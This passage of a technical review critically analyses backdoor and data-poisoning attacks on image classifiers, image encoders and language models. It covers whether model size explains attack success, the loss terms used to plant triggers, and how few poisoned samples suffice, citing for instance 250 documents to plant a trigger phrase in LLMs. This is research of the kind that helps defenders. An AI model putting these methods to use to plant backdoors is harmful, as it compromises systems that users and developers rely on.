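A mean success rate of 46.6% over 20 runs could mean that all 20 backdoors work about half the time, or that about nine nearly always work and eleven hardly ever do. The difference matters to someone trying to pass as an employee, because a second attempt may well succeed if the backdoor works half the time but is pointless if it hardly ever works.

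Yao and colleagues don't report individual runs or how much they varied, and the two theses don't include a measure of this variation either. There is some reason to expect each run to either mostly succeed or mostly fail. Within a run, the attacker aims all the stamped images at the same recorded vector, so a badly placed vector makes many of them fail together. Agarwal and colleagues also found that few-shot classifiers are very sensitive to which examples they learn from.

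The researchers say they made 16 iris runs because each person has 16 pictures, a reason that makes sense only if each run used a different picture of the same person. In the politician test, they say they averaged over the 10 images. If they did the same in every test, each mean covers many pictures but perhaps only one target person or digit. Some people or digits may be easier targets than others, and the means would not show this.

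The missing spread has an upper limit because every success rate lies between 0 and 1. For a mean p, the standard deviation is at most √(p(1 − p)), which occurs when each run either succeeds completely or fails completely. Dividing by the square root of the number of runs gives a standard error of at most about 11 points for digits, 10 for traffic signs and irises, and 6 for faces. The 46-point gap between digits and faces is too large to be due to chance. If the standard errors were that large, though, the 8.5-point gap between irises and traffic signs could easily be chance, and the 23.5-point gap between digits and traffic signs would be only about 1.5 standard errors of the difference.

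Each multi-image figure may come from a single run, which would make 100% weaker evidence than it appears. If every run either succeeded or failed completely and the formula above held for irises, a 21.4% failure rate with one image would imply 8.5% with three. A single run with three images would then still show 100% success about nine times out of ten.

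## Is model size the reason the smallest model lost most?

Yao and colleagues believe it is. Their small model, used for digits, lost more than the models for the other three tasks. They suggest that larger models have "higher capacity (or freedom)" to adjust their features when the attacker changes the weights, so the attacker can still plant the trigger with only one image. Because the teacher models used for transfer learning are large, they conclude that one target image is enough for a highly effective attack.

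No experiment in the paper varies model size alone, and neither Yao's thesis nor Li's adds a new test. Yao's thesis repeats the explanation but softens the conclusion slightly, changing "is" highly effective to "can be" highly effective.

Model size is still a plausible reason the smallest model lost most. The attacker's tuning has to keep clean images correctly labelled while moving stamped images to the recorded vector, and it has less room for error when that vector comes from a single unusual image rather than an average of 45. A network with more adjustable weights has more ways to meet both demands, while a smaller network may have to trade one off against the other.

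In the two-class example above, the chance that a single-image attack fails depends on (d/2 − g)/s, where d is the distance between the class means, s is the spread within a class along the line between them, and g is how far the stamped images fall short of the recorded vector. According to the capacity explanation, g is larger in small networks.

### How large the networks were

Yao and colleagues list each network's layers but not its parameter count, input size or padding (a border of zeros that keeps an image from shrinking as it passes through a convolutional layer). The parameter counts below assume greyscale images of digits at 28 by 28 pixels, colour images of signs at 32 by 32 and colour images of faces at 224 by 224.

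Most of the digit classifier's parameters are in its first fully connected layer. Without padding, that layer has 4 × 4 × 32 = 512 inputs and (512 + 1) × 512, or about 263,000, parameters. With padding, it has 1,568 inputs and about 803,000 parameters. The lower figure for traffic signs assumes padding in every other convolutional layer, because without any padding the image would shrink to a single pixel, too small for the last 2 by 2 pooling step.

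| Task | All parameters | Parameters up to the planting layer | Convolutional parameters only | Points lost with one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.28–0.82 million | 0.28–0.82 million | 0.013 million | 50.0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.57–1.36 million | 0.29 million | 0.29 million | 29.9 |
| Irises | 145 million | 134 million | 14.7 million | 21.4 |
| Faces | 145 million | 117 million | 14.7 million | 7.6 |

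Yao and colleagues group the traffic-sign network with the large models when they discuss their results, but call it medium in their appendix. Its total parameter count is far closer to the digit network's than to the face network's.

### How well size fits the losses

The traffic-sign network has roughly twice as many parameters as the digit network when both are counted with the same padding convention, and it lost 20 fewer points. The face network has between 107 and 254 times as many parameters as the traffic-sign network, but its loss was only 8.5 points smaller on irises and 22.3 points smaller on faces. The loss therefore shrank by about 20 points for the first doubling in size, and averaged one to three points less for each doubling after that.

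Model size could still explain this pattern if extra capacity helps only until a model has enough. But the threshold would have to lie between two networks of fairly similar size, and the evidence for it is only one task on each side.

Total parameters may also be the wrong measure of model size, because only the weights up to the planting layer affect the feature vectors that the attacker is trying to move. The traffic-sign network has 0.29 million such weights, either about as many as the digit network or a third as many, depending on the padding. By this measure the traffic-sign network is no larger than the digit network, so size can't explain why it lost less.

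Model size explains the results much better if only convolutional parameters are counted. The traffic-sign network then has 22 times as many parameters as the digit network, and the face network has 51 times as many as the traffic-sign network. This count has some justification, since Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that convolutional networks fit more images per parameter than fully connected ones. But the networks' ranking by size changes with which parameters are counted, so it only weakly supports an explanation based on size.

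The comparison between faces and irises fits the model-size explanation less well, because both attacks used the same 16-layer network. The iris attack had slightly more weights to adjust, since its planting layer was one layer later, yet it lost 21.4 points, compared with 7.6 for faces. This 13.8-point difference is larger than the difference between irises and traffic signs, even though those two networks differ in size by a factor of at least 100.

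Chance could explain some of the smallest model's greater loss. If every run either succeeded or failed completely, the standard error of the gap in success between faces and irises would be about 12 points. In the tests with photographs from other sources, which reused the same network, the iris attack also lost more than the politician attack, but the losses were close, at 13.7 and 9.8 points.

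Another reason to doubt that model size is the cause is that the digit network could learn the backdoor. With 45 target images, the attack succeeded on 96.6% of triggered inputs. The single-image attack requires the same kind of change, moving triggered inputs to one recorded vector, and differs only in the position of that vector. Using one image instead of 45 also did not reduce clean accuracy.

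### Could an untypical image need more room?

However, the position of the vector might matter. Moving stamped images to an odd point near the edge of a class may require a more complicated function than moving them to its centre, since moving them to the centre may fit easily with what the network has already learned.

Research on memorisation gives this reply some support. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained small convolutional networks of eight widths on 3,125 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Networks across a broad range of widths could fit the data with its true labels. With random labels, the width needed grew by about a third each time the number of images doubled, so images that follow no pattern do take up a network's capacity.

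*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) reports that after noise examples were added to the MNIST digits, reaching the best accuracy on held-out images required a higher-capacity model. The paper hypothesizes that extra capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it learns from the real data, which is close to what the attacker needs. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, however, it reports no relationship between capacity and held-out accuracy.

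Both experiments involve many arbitrary examples, whereas the attacker has one odd image, which needs little storage. *Déjà Vu* (2018), a study of how convolutional networks memorise images, gives the number of bits needed to record which n images out of N belong to a chosen set as log₂ of the number of possible sets. For one image among 30,000, this is log₂ 30,000, or about 15 bits. The study approximates a network's capacity by its number of parameters, and the digit network has at least 278,000.

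If anything needs extra capacity, it is therefore moving thousands of different stamped digits to the odd image's feature vector, not storing the image itself. Even then, the network can learn one rule for all the stamped digits, because each carries the same square in the same corner. Yao and colleagues could have checked the reply by reporting how close the stamped images came to the recorded vector on each network, but they give only success rates.

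### What else changed along with size

The four tasks differed in many ways besides the size of the network.

| | Digits | Traffic signs | Faces | Irises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes in the teacher's original training | 5 | 43 | 2,622 | 2,622 |
| Images in that training | 30,000 | 39,000 | 2.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Student's task compared with teacher's | Same kind | Same kind | Same kind | Different |
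| Contents of one class | A digit in many people's handwriting | One type of sign | One person's face | One person's irises |
| Entries in the feature vector at the planting layer | 512 | 512 or 2,048 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Layers the user trains | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Target images in the multi-image attack | 45 | 50 | 45 | 3 |

How much the images in a class vary may matter a great deal. People write a 7 with or without a crossbar, upright or slanted, while stop signs follow a standard design and photographs of one person show the same face. A single picture could easily be less representative of a handwritten digit than of a sign or a person, whatever network the attacker uses.

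The width of the planting layer could also matter. The few-shot error formula that St-Yves and colleagues applied to brain activity includes a noise term of 1/(D · m), where D is the effective number of directions in which a class varies and m is the number of examples. Doubling either D or m halves this term. A class can vary in more directions in a layer with 4,096 entries than in one with 512, although it may use only a small fraction of them.

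The small number of target images in the multi-image iris attack matters little for this comparison, because that attack already succeeded every time.

Yao and colleagues' results show that the data can affect an attack's success even when the network stays the same. On faces, their multi-image attack's success rose by 16 points when they used non-target images of eight people instead of two.

### Broad pre-training as a rival explanation

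The teacher's original training is the most interesting of these differences. A network trained to tell 2,622 people apart has had to learn which features distinguish people in general. Its feature vectors for photographs of a new person may therefore already be similar, so any one photograph would represent that person well. A network trained only on the digits 0 to 4 is much less likely to have learned what all 7s have in common. On this account, the digit attack lost most because s was large relative to d, not because g was large.

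Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, tested this idea outside the context of backdoors. They trained classifiers on 5, 10, 20 and up to 60 classes, then measured how tightly images of entirely new classes clustered in the last inner layer. Their measure for two classes is

V = (v₁ + v₂) / (2 · |μ₁ − μ₂|²)

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two classes' feature vectors and μ₁ and μ₂ are their means. A small V means tight, well-separated clusters. As the number of training classes rose, V for the new classes fell, and accuracy with five examples per class consistently improved.

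This comparison kept the network design fixed, so size can't be the cause. The smallest training set had five classes, like Yao and colleagues' digit teacher. Galanti and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the error of a classifier that picks the nearest class mean, 16(k − 1) · V · (1 + 1/n) for k classes and n examples of each. More examples can at most halve this limit, whereas reducing V lowers it in proportion. The limit is very loose, however. With five classes and one example of each, it is 1 or more, and therefore uninformative, unless V is below 1/128.

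Adding classes usually means adding images too, so the total amount of data might be responsible. *Impact of base dataset design on few-shot image classification* (2020) kept the number of labelled images fixed and found that the balance between the number of classes and the number of images per class still had a major effect on few-shot accuracy. The similarity between the training classes and the new ones was also crucial.

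That second finding could explain the gap between faces and irises, which model size does not. The teacher was trained on 2.6 million face photographs, so its features should suit a new face better than a new iris. The attacker retrained the network on 8,000 pictures of 480 people's irises before planting the backdoor, which would have narrowed the difference, but this was still far fewer images than the teacher's face training set.

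The rival explanation also has a problem with digits. If the digit teacher's features were poor at separating new digits, its student should have been inaccurate, but the student classified 97.5% of clean images correctly, the highest of the four tasks. This is partly because it had only five classes to choose from and thousands of training images for each. A final layer trained on that much data can find a good boundary even when the classes are spread out and many images lie close to that boundary. Still, a wide spread can explain the failures on digits only if the stamped images also missed the recorded vector.

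Both explanations may therefore be partly right. A shortfall does more harm when a class is widely spread, and the digit attack could have had both a shortfall and a widely spread class.

Experiments on ordinary few-shot classification show a similar interaction. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) pre-trained networks of different sizes on three image collections and tested them on new tasks. With one example per class, larger networks did better than smaller ones if the pre-training collection was large. The benefit of size shrank on the smallest collection, and small networks gained little from more pre-training data or even got worse. Size mattered in these experiments because it let the network learn better features from broad data.

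Popular teachers tend to be both large and broadly trained, so one target image might be enough against them even if capacity isn't the reason. Yao and colleagues' practical conclusion might not extend to a large network trained on a narrow set of classes, which their experiments did not include.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A direct test would vary network size and pre-training breadth independently, with everything else the same. Researchers could run it on handwritten characters, using a small and a large version of one network design. They would pre-train one copy of each version on the digits 0 to 4 and another on those digits plus a few dozen letters, with the same total number of images. The student's task would be to classify the digits 5 to 9 in all four cases.

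Widening a whole network also widens the planting layer, so that layer would need to be kept at the same number of entries in both versions. Each target image should be used against all four teachers, so that an unusually good or bad image affects them equally. With 100 target images, each tested separately, the standard error of a mean success rate would be at most 5 percentage points. The researchers should also publish the individual results and repeat the attack with three, five, ten and 45 images to show how quickly the loss disappears.

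Success rates alone would not show why an attack fails. The shortfall g can be measured directly as the distance between the stamped images' feature vectors and the recorded one. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026) provides a suitable measure of the spread. It divides a class's variance along the line between two class means by the squared distance between those means, which is s²/d² in the notation used here.

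The choice of measure matters. When Luthra and colleagues trained image encoders without labels, s²/d² fell from roughly 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.13, while the version that counts variance in every direction fell only modestly. In the two-class example, that drop in s²/d² would reduce the chance that a single image lands on the wrong side from 24–36% to 0.2–8%, without any change in network size.

If capacity is the cause, the large networks should lose less than the small ones whether their pre-training was broad or narrow, and they should have a smaller g. If breadth of pre-training is the cause, the broadly trained networks should lose less than the narrowly trained ones at either size, with a smaller s²/d² and about the same g. The *Big Transfer* results suggest that the large, broadly trained network might lose less than either effect alone would predict.

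The researchers could use the same data to test the claim about untypical images more directly, by comparing, within each network, target images near the centre of their class with those near its edge. If the small network had a larger shortfall for edge images than for central ones, and the large network did not, that result would provide the evidence that Yao and colleagues' explanation currently lacks.

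## Do larger models take backdoors more easily when only size is varied?

In the image experiments that come closest to varying size alone, larger models take backdoors more easily, especially when the attacker has few poisoned samples. But these experiments count poisoned samples, and none varies the number of target images. A poisoned sample's false label or caption ties the backdoor directly to the target class, whereas in Yao and colleagues' attack only the target images make that connection. These studies can therefore show whether larger networks learn backdoors more easily, as the capacity explanation assumes, but not whether size makes up for having one target image instead of 45.

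### The same design at several sizes

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked CLIP, a model that learns from captioned images instead of labelled ones. CLIP's image encoder turns an image into a feature vector, and its text encoder does the same for a caption. Training makes the two vectors similar when the caption belongs to the image and dissimilar when it doesn't. To classify an image, a user compares its vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

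The attacker pastes a small checkerboard square on various images and gives each one a caption about the target class. Training could fit these pairs by moving the captions' vectors instead of the images', which would not help the attacker. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions to make moving the image vectors easier. With 300 poisoned samples among 3 million captioned images, the model classified about half of the images with the square as the target class.

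Measuring success rates this way took 32 trained models for each setting and nearly 10,000 hours of GPU time in all. To compare sizes with only eight models per setting, the researchers used a less noisy measure, the backdoor z-score:

z = (mean similarity of two triggered images − mean similarity of two clean images) / spread of the clean similarities

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. In one backdoored model, pairs of clean images had a typical similarity of 0.1 and pairs of triggered images 0.78, which is five standard deviations higher. The printed formula divides this gap by the variance, but the reported scores only make sense if it is divided by the standard deviation. If 0.68 is five standard deviations, one standard deviation is about 0.14, and dividing by the variance would give a score of about 37.

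The z-score measures how tightly triggered images cluster, not which class they end up in. Carlini and Terzis justify using it by showing that two images are much more likely to share a class when their vectors are similar, but a tight cluster in the wrong class would also get a high score.

The largest model was shrunk to about 30 million parameters because training anything bigger would have cost too much. The attack never worked on models with 1 million parameters. With 5 million, the score was sometimes 5.4 and sometimes 0.3. With 30 million, it was always between 5.1 and 5.9.

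The results at 5 million parameters show that the same attack on the same design can work fully in one training run and fail almost completely in another. Yao and colleagues' single-image runs on digits may also have been a mix of full successes and near-complete failures.

The larger CLIP models were also more accurate on clean images, so the experiment can't show whether they took the backdoor more easily because they had spare capacity or because they had learned better features. A small model may lack the capacity to learn much about either captioned photographs or the trigger square.

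The number of poisoned samples probably also affects this comparison, but Carlini and Terzis do not state how many they used in the size test. In a separate test, they varied the amount of training data while keeping the model the same. With 300 poisoned samples, the score hardly changed as the training set grew from 50,000 to 3 million images, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, the score stayed high up to a million images and then dropped. A size test with 75 poisoned samples would therefore have been much closer to the point where the attack weakens than one with 300.

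Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, also kept one design and changed its width. They compared a nine-layer CIFAR-10 network with a thin version, which had half as many filters in each convolutional layer, and a wide version, which had more. The wider the network, the easier it was to insert a backdoor. The same was true of a network that classifies tweets as positive or negative. Versions with an internal dimension of 100 or 200 took the backdoor easily, and those with 50 or 25 took it less easily. The small versions were again worse at their main task.

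Their attack differs from an attack that uses a stamped trigger in two ways. First, it takes place in federated learning, where many users each train a copy of the model on private data and a server averages the copies. Training by honest users can erase the backdoor between the attacker's turns, and the network's size may affect how quickly that happens. Second, it uses rare natural images, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes that the attacker labels "truck", instead of images with an added trigger pattern.

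Unusual planes have less in common with each other than images that all have the same square in the same corner. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether exceptions take up capacity than of whether a larger network learns a trigger more easily. It is relevant to whether an untypical target image needs extra capacity, although Wang and colleagues used many unusual images rather than one.

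### Related and unrelated designs

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, compared ResNet18 and ResNet50, image classifiers from the same family with about 11 million and 24 million parameters. They further trained pre-trained copies of both on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The trigger was a pattern spread over the whole image, and each poisoned image carried the label of the class after its true one in the list.

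| Poisoned share | Passes through the data | ResNet18 success | ResNet50 success | ResNet18 clean accuracy | ResNet50 clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6% | 72.0% | 95.9% | 97.8% |
| 5% | 50 | 52.6% | 80.7% | 97.4% | 98.8% |
| 15% | 10 | 88.0% | 94.4% | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| 15% | 50 | 88.9% | 95.1% | 97.2% | 98.9% |

With 5% of the images poisoned, the backdoor's success rate was 28 to 30 percentage points higher on the larger network. With 15% poisoned, the difference was only about 6 points.

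This backdoor gives a triggered image the label of the next class, so the network must recognise both the trigger and what the image shows. ResNet50 is better at recognising what an image shows, but its clean accuracy was only one to three points higher, too little to explain a gap of 30 points. The comparison doesn't isolate size, because the two networks also differ in depth and in the blocks that make them up. Cinà and colleagues give only one figure for each setting, so some of the gap could be chance.

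The broadest comparison gives the capacity explanation the least support. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, trained 11,120 backdoored models and concluded that large, high-capacity models are more vulnerable. They tested AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, poisoning between 0.5% and 2% of the training images. VGG-19, which they note has the most neurons of the four designs, was usually the most vulnerable, and AlexNet was usually the most robust. The gap between VGG-19 and the others was clearest on CIFAR-10 at the lowest poisoning rate, and ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet became about as vulnerable as VGG-19 when the rate rose.

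The ranking does not follow parameter count. AlexNet has about 60 million parameters, roughly as many as ResNet-152 and ten times as many as GoogLeNet, yet it resisted the attack better than either. Most of VGG-19's weights also can't have stored the backdoor, because in every network except AlexNet, Abad and colleagues trained just the final layer and the batch-normalisation layers, which only rescale features.

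When they froze AlexNet in the same way, the attack success rate was nearly zero. When they then let all of its fully connected layers train, the network began to learn the backdoor. They say AlexNet's robustness is not merely due to its smaller capacity, and they suspect the placement of its dropout layers, which switch off random units during training. AlexNet and VGG-19 have very similar fully connected layers but place dropout differently.

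The trigger's size could also matter more than the choice of network. In one of the digit experiments on AlexNet, a square trigger 4% or 6% as wide as the image succeeded about 10% of the time, while one 8% as wide succeeded up to 80% of the time.

### More flexibility with the same number of weights

Capacity can change without any change in the number of parameters. Cinà and colleagues tested this with simpler classifiers that separate two classes, such as airplanes and frogs. They trained them to minimise

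L(clean) + β · L(poisoned) + λ · Ω(w)

Each L measures the classifier's error on one part of the training data, and Ω(w) grows with the size of the weights w. A larger λ penalises large weights more, which makes the classifier more rigid. β controls how much the poisoned samples count, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as clean samples). A classifier that learns the backdoor easily will start giving triggered images the attacker's label while β is still small.

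Rigid classifiers learned the backdoor more slowly than flexible ones, or not at all. With 10% of the training data poisoned, classifiers at some settings were accurate on clean images but the attack rarely succeeded. At those settings, the classifier was flexible enough to learn its ordinary task but not the backdoor as well.

As the linear classifiers learned the backdoor, their weights grew, particularly where the trigger sat in the image. A strong penalty makes the backdoor harder to learn because it prevents that growth. A larger or more visible trigger works with smaller weights, and it left fewer settings that were both accurate and robust.

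Changing λ doesn't change the number of weights in a linear classifier, so these experiments separate capacity from parameter count better than any comparison between networks does. They support the idea that a backdoor needs spare capacity.

### Spare capacity in theory

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, make this idea precise for problems with two classes. They consider a family of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and a trigger that doesn't change what an image really shows. Some inputs, such as digits with a lit pixel in the corner, practically never occur in the real data. The family's memorisation capacity is the largest number of separate sets of such inputs to which its members can assign any combination of labels while still classifying the real data correctly.

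They prove that a backdoor attack is possible if and only if this capacity, counted over sets of triggered images, is at least one. The family contains a classifier that labels every clean image correctly and gives every triggered image the attacker's label only in that case. A training method that fits all the labels will then learn the backdoor, given enough poisoned samples.

A linear classifier for digits can hold a backdoor in a single weight. Suppose it chooses the class by whether an image's score is positive, all clean scores lie between −5 and 5, and the corner pixel is 0 in every clean image. Giving that pixel a weight of 6 changes no clean score, but it adds 6 to the score of any image where the pixel is 1, which makes the score positive. In general, if images have d pixels but the real ones vary in only s dimensions, the memorisation capacity is at least d − s.

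A larger model does not always have spare memorisation capacity. Manoj and Blum also describe linear classifiers whose data fill a whole convex region, leaving no unused directions. These classifiers have zero memorisation capacity, however many dimensions the data have.

In another of their examples, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the classifier can switch its label only a limited number of times across that range. Its memorisation capacity depends on how much flexibility the ordinary task leaves unused. If the true labels switch three times and the classifier may switch nine times, six switches are left over. Labelling one isolated point differently takes two, so the capacity is at least three.

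The theory does not imply that richer models need fewer poisoned samples. The number that Manoj and Blum prove to be sufficient grows in proportion to

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the share of triggered images that may escape the backdoor and δ is the probability that the attack falls short of that goal. V is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. Richer families have a larger V, so by this formula they need more poisoned samples, the opposite of what the image experiments found.

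These results are compatible, because the formula gives a number of poisoned samples that is always enough, which may be more than the minimum needed. That number must be enough even if training picks a classifier that fits the labels by memorising each poisoned sample separately and ignoring the trigger. Ordinary training seems to learn the shared trigger from far fewer samples. Even so, the theory gives no reason to expect that capacity beyond what one backdoor requires reduces the number of poisoned samples an attack needs. In this framework, extra memorisation capacity lets the attacker plant more backdoors at the same time, each with its own trigger.

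### When one poisoned sample is enough

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that an attacker can sometimes succeed with a single poisoned sample. The attacker doesn't need to see any of the training data, but does need to know the number of training examples (n), the maximum length of an input vector (R), and the details of the model and its training.

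The attacker picks a random direction in the input space. In a space with many dimensions, such a direction is nearly perpendicular to all the training examples, so the cosine of the angle between it and any example is at most a small number τ. The attacker then adds one sample of length r in that direction, with the label they want.

For a linear classifier trained with a common loss called the hinge loss, the argument is short. After training, the weight vector is C times a sum over the examples that the classifier has not yet put safely on the correct side, where C sets how heavily training penalises errors. If the poisoned sample is one of them, it contributes C · r² to its own score. The clean examples can lower that score by at most C · n · τ · R · r. A score above 1 counts as safe, so if

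C · (r² − n · τ · R · r) > 1

the sample's score would be above 1, which contradicts the assumption that it was not yet safe. Training must therefore put the sample on the side the attacker wants. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds a scaled copy of the same vector to any input.

A single poisoned sample is enough only if it is long enough. With C = 1, R = 1, n = 1,000 and τ = 0.1, r must be just over 100, so the poisoned sample has to be about 100 times as long as the longest clean example. If the clean data don't use the chosen direction at all, as with the always-dark corner pixel in the digit images, τ is 0 and any length above 1 works, whatever the size of the training set.

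The formula covers the worst case, in which all the clean examples counteract the poisoned one, and the attack needed much less in practice. Peinemann and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into vehicles and animals, and the attack succeeded completely with a poisoned sample no longer than the longest clean image. But the vector that activated the backdoor was about four times that length. Adding it to a photograph takes the input far outside the normal range, and the researchers did not study whether a defender would notice.

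The proof extends to ReLU networks, which set negative values to zero between layers, but under narrow conditions. The network must have no biases and very wide layers, the training loss must be the squared error, and the weights must stay close to their random starting values throughout training. The attacker must also know how sharply the trained network's output can change near the poisoned sample. Although the proof assumes very wide layers, Peinemann and colleagues did not compare wide networks with narrow ones, so their result does not show that wider networks are easier targets.

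### Fixed features and learned features

Weights that stay close to their starting values compute almost the same features after training as before. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, show that this is the more expensive case for an attacker. They analyse a single artificial neuron that computes

f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

and chooses between two classes by the sign of f(x). The attacker corrupts a fraction π of one class by adding a trigger of strength α and switching the label.

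When β is zero, the neuron is a linear classifier with fixed features. Training on the poisoned samples tilts w towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. Adding the trigger to a test input moves the input a distance α in that direction, so its score changes in proportion to πα × α = πα².

When the neuron can learn a feature, u lines up with the trigger and the squared term detects it. Training makes the size of β proportional to πα², and squaring the trigger's strength, α, contributes another factor of α², so the effect on the score is proportional to πα⁴.

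Suppose the attacker has only a hundredth as many poisoned samples. With fixed features, α² must be 100 times larger to keep the same success rate, so the trigger must be 10 times stronger. With a learned feature, α⁴ must be 100 times larger, so the trigger needs to be only about 3.2 times stronger.

These laws hold when the poisoned fraction is small and the trigger's direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes. Seddik and Seddik also assume that the learned feature aligns perfectly with the trigger. When they trained all parts of the neuron together, the alignment reached 60% to 95% of its maximum.

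The main tests on image datasets used random points from normal distributions fitted to the images, not the actual images. With 1% poison and a trigger strength of 1, the attack on the MNIST-based version succeeded 97% of the time with a learned feature and 15% of the time with fixed ones. In a separate test, a neural network that learned its features always needed a weaker trigger than the same network with fixed features.

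None of this work varies model size. A larger network doesn't necessarily do more feature learning, and the very wide networks in the one-sample proof do hardly any. But feature learning may explain some differences that researchers have attributed to capacity. AlexNet resisted the backdoor almost completely while its features were frozen, and began to learn it when more layers were made trainable. Abad and colleagues also concluded that attacks are easier on models trained from scratch than in transfer learning.

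In all four of Yao and colleagues' attacks, the attacker's tuning changed the features before the user froze them, so a simple contrast between fixed and learned features can't explain why the digit attack lost the most. But the networks may have differed in how much their features could change.

### Language models

Experiments on language models cover far larger sizes. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not reliably enough. Making the model about 22 times larger therefore changed the number needed by at most a factor of 2.5.

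The larger models also trained on proportionally more clean text, so the same 250 documents made up a much smaller share of their training data. Larger models might learn a backdoor more easily while the extra clean text makes it harder, with the two effects roughly cancelling out.

The CLIP experiments give some evidence against such cancellation. With 300 poisoned samples, sixty times as much training data barely affected the attack, so a larger model would have had little to offset. With 75 poisoned samples, the extra data did weaken the attack. Cancellation is therefore more plausible when the number of poisoned samples is close to the minimum that works.

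Seddik and Seddik present their analysis as a possible mechanism for the language-model result, but it only partly fits. Under their analysis, a 22-fold fall in the poisoned share should require a trigger about 2.2 times stronger with learned features, or 4.7 times stronger with fixed ones, but the trigger phrase was equally effective at every model size. This is consistent with the theory if the phrase was already stronger than necessary for the smallest model, though nobody has measured a phrase's strength as the theory defines it.

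A 2026 study of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a user trains while the rest of the model stays frozen, found that a language model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples to learn a backdoor than one with 1.5 billion. Users normally choose an adapter's training data to suit the task, so a larger model need not be trained on extra clean text, which could hide the effect of its size. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and they may have differed in other ways.

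### A threshold that depends on the task

Most of these findings fit a pattern in which size matters when a network can only just learn the backdoor from the samples available, and matters little once it can learn the backdoor easily. The gap between ResNet18 and ResNet50 shrank as the poisoned share rose, and so did VGG-19's lead over ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet. If the smallest of Souly and colleagues' models already had ample capacity for the backdoor, a larger one would gain little. The adapter study fits less well, because size still made a difference above 1.5 billion parameters.

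The findings conflict more clearly over where the threshold lies. CLIP models with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, yet Yao and colleagues' smaller digit network learned one well from 45 target images. Spare capacity can explain this, because telling five digits apart leaves much more of a network unused than matching 3 million photographs with their captions. A threshold measured in parameters on one task is therefore a poor guide to the threshold on another.

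Capacity can explain the drop in attack success on digits only if having one target image instead of 45 raised the network size needed for that task above the size of the digit network. The nearest parallel is the two ResNets trained with fewer poisoned samples. After ten passes through the data, cutting the poisoned share from 15% to 5% lowered attack success by 46 points for ResNet18 and only 22 for ResNet50. The smaller network lost more, as Yao and colleagues' smallest network did. But ResNet18 had fewer examples of the trigger to learn from, while the digit network had plenty of triggered images but a less reliable vector to move them towards.

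## Is one target image enough for large image encoders?

Papers on attacks against image encoders report the number of target images, and several use only one. They come closer to testing Yao and colleagues' claim about large models than the experiments on model size, which measured the number of poisoned samples.

An image encoder turns an image into a feature vector and has no classes of its own. Developers often train one by contrastive learning, which makes the feature vectors of two altered copies of the same image similar and those of different images dissimilar. A user then passes labelled images through the encoder and trains a small classifier on the resulting feature vectors, while the whole encoder stays frozen.

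In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong used one target image to plant backdoors in encoders from Google and OpenAI, and the backdoors worked on at least 98.9% of triggered inputs. On a smaller encoder, they found that swapping the target image for another of the same class could reduce the success rate to almost nothing.

### Changing the encoder directly

To use the latent backdoor on an encoder, an attacker must first build a teacher classifier on top of it, which takes labelled images from the user's task. Jia and his co-authors skip this step. Their attacker needs a clean encoder f, at least one target image and a collection of unlabelled images, and adjusts a copy of the encoder, f′, to reduce

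L = L₀ + λ₁ · L₁ + λ₂ · L₂

Each term is the negative of an average cosine similarity, so reducing it makes two sets of feature vectors more alike. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms. Jia and colleagues removed each term in turn from an attack on an encoder trained on CIFAR-10. The student classified photographs from STL10, a ten-class dataset, and the target class was trucks.

| Term | Feature vectors it makes similar | Success without the term | Clean accuracy without the term |
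|---|---|---|---|
| L₀ | Triggered images and the target image, both in f′ | 9.48% | 76.48% |
| L₁ | The target image in f′ and in f | 59.15% | 75.85% |
| L₂ | Clean unlabelled images in f′ and in f | 9.09% | 50.08% |
| None removed | | 99.73% | 76.18% |

L₀ creates the backdoor, but tuning can reduce L₀ by moving the target image's vector towards those of the triggered images and away from those of the other trucks. L₁ prevents this by keeping the target image's vector near its original position. The latent backdoor does not need this term because the attacker records a fixed vector before tuning the weights.

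L₂ keeps the features of clean images in place. Without it, the student lost 26 points of accuracy and misclassified the target image itself, so the backdoor failed too.

In the tests on Google's encoder, the trigger was a plain white square covering about 5% of the image. Plain squares of nearly the same relative size had failed in Yao and colleagues' experiments, where the attacker needed an optimised pattern. The optimised pattern was therefore probably necessary only for their procedure or their models.

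The unlabelled images do not have to resemble the images in the user's task. When the attacker used photographs of food, the attack on the CIFAR-10 encoder still succeeded 98.15% of the time on STL10, 93.27% on traffic signs and 84.80% on house-number digits. The attacker needs to know one class the user will add, but needs to know much less about the other classes than in the latent backdoor attack.

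### One image against Google's encoder and CLIP

Google trained its encoder on ImageNet, and OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images. Jia and colleagues took one target image from the internet for each task. They tested CLIP both with a trained classifier and without one, by matching images to captions.

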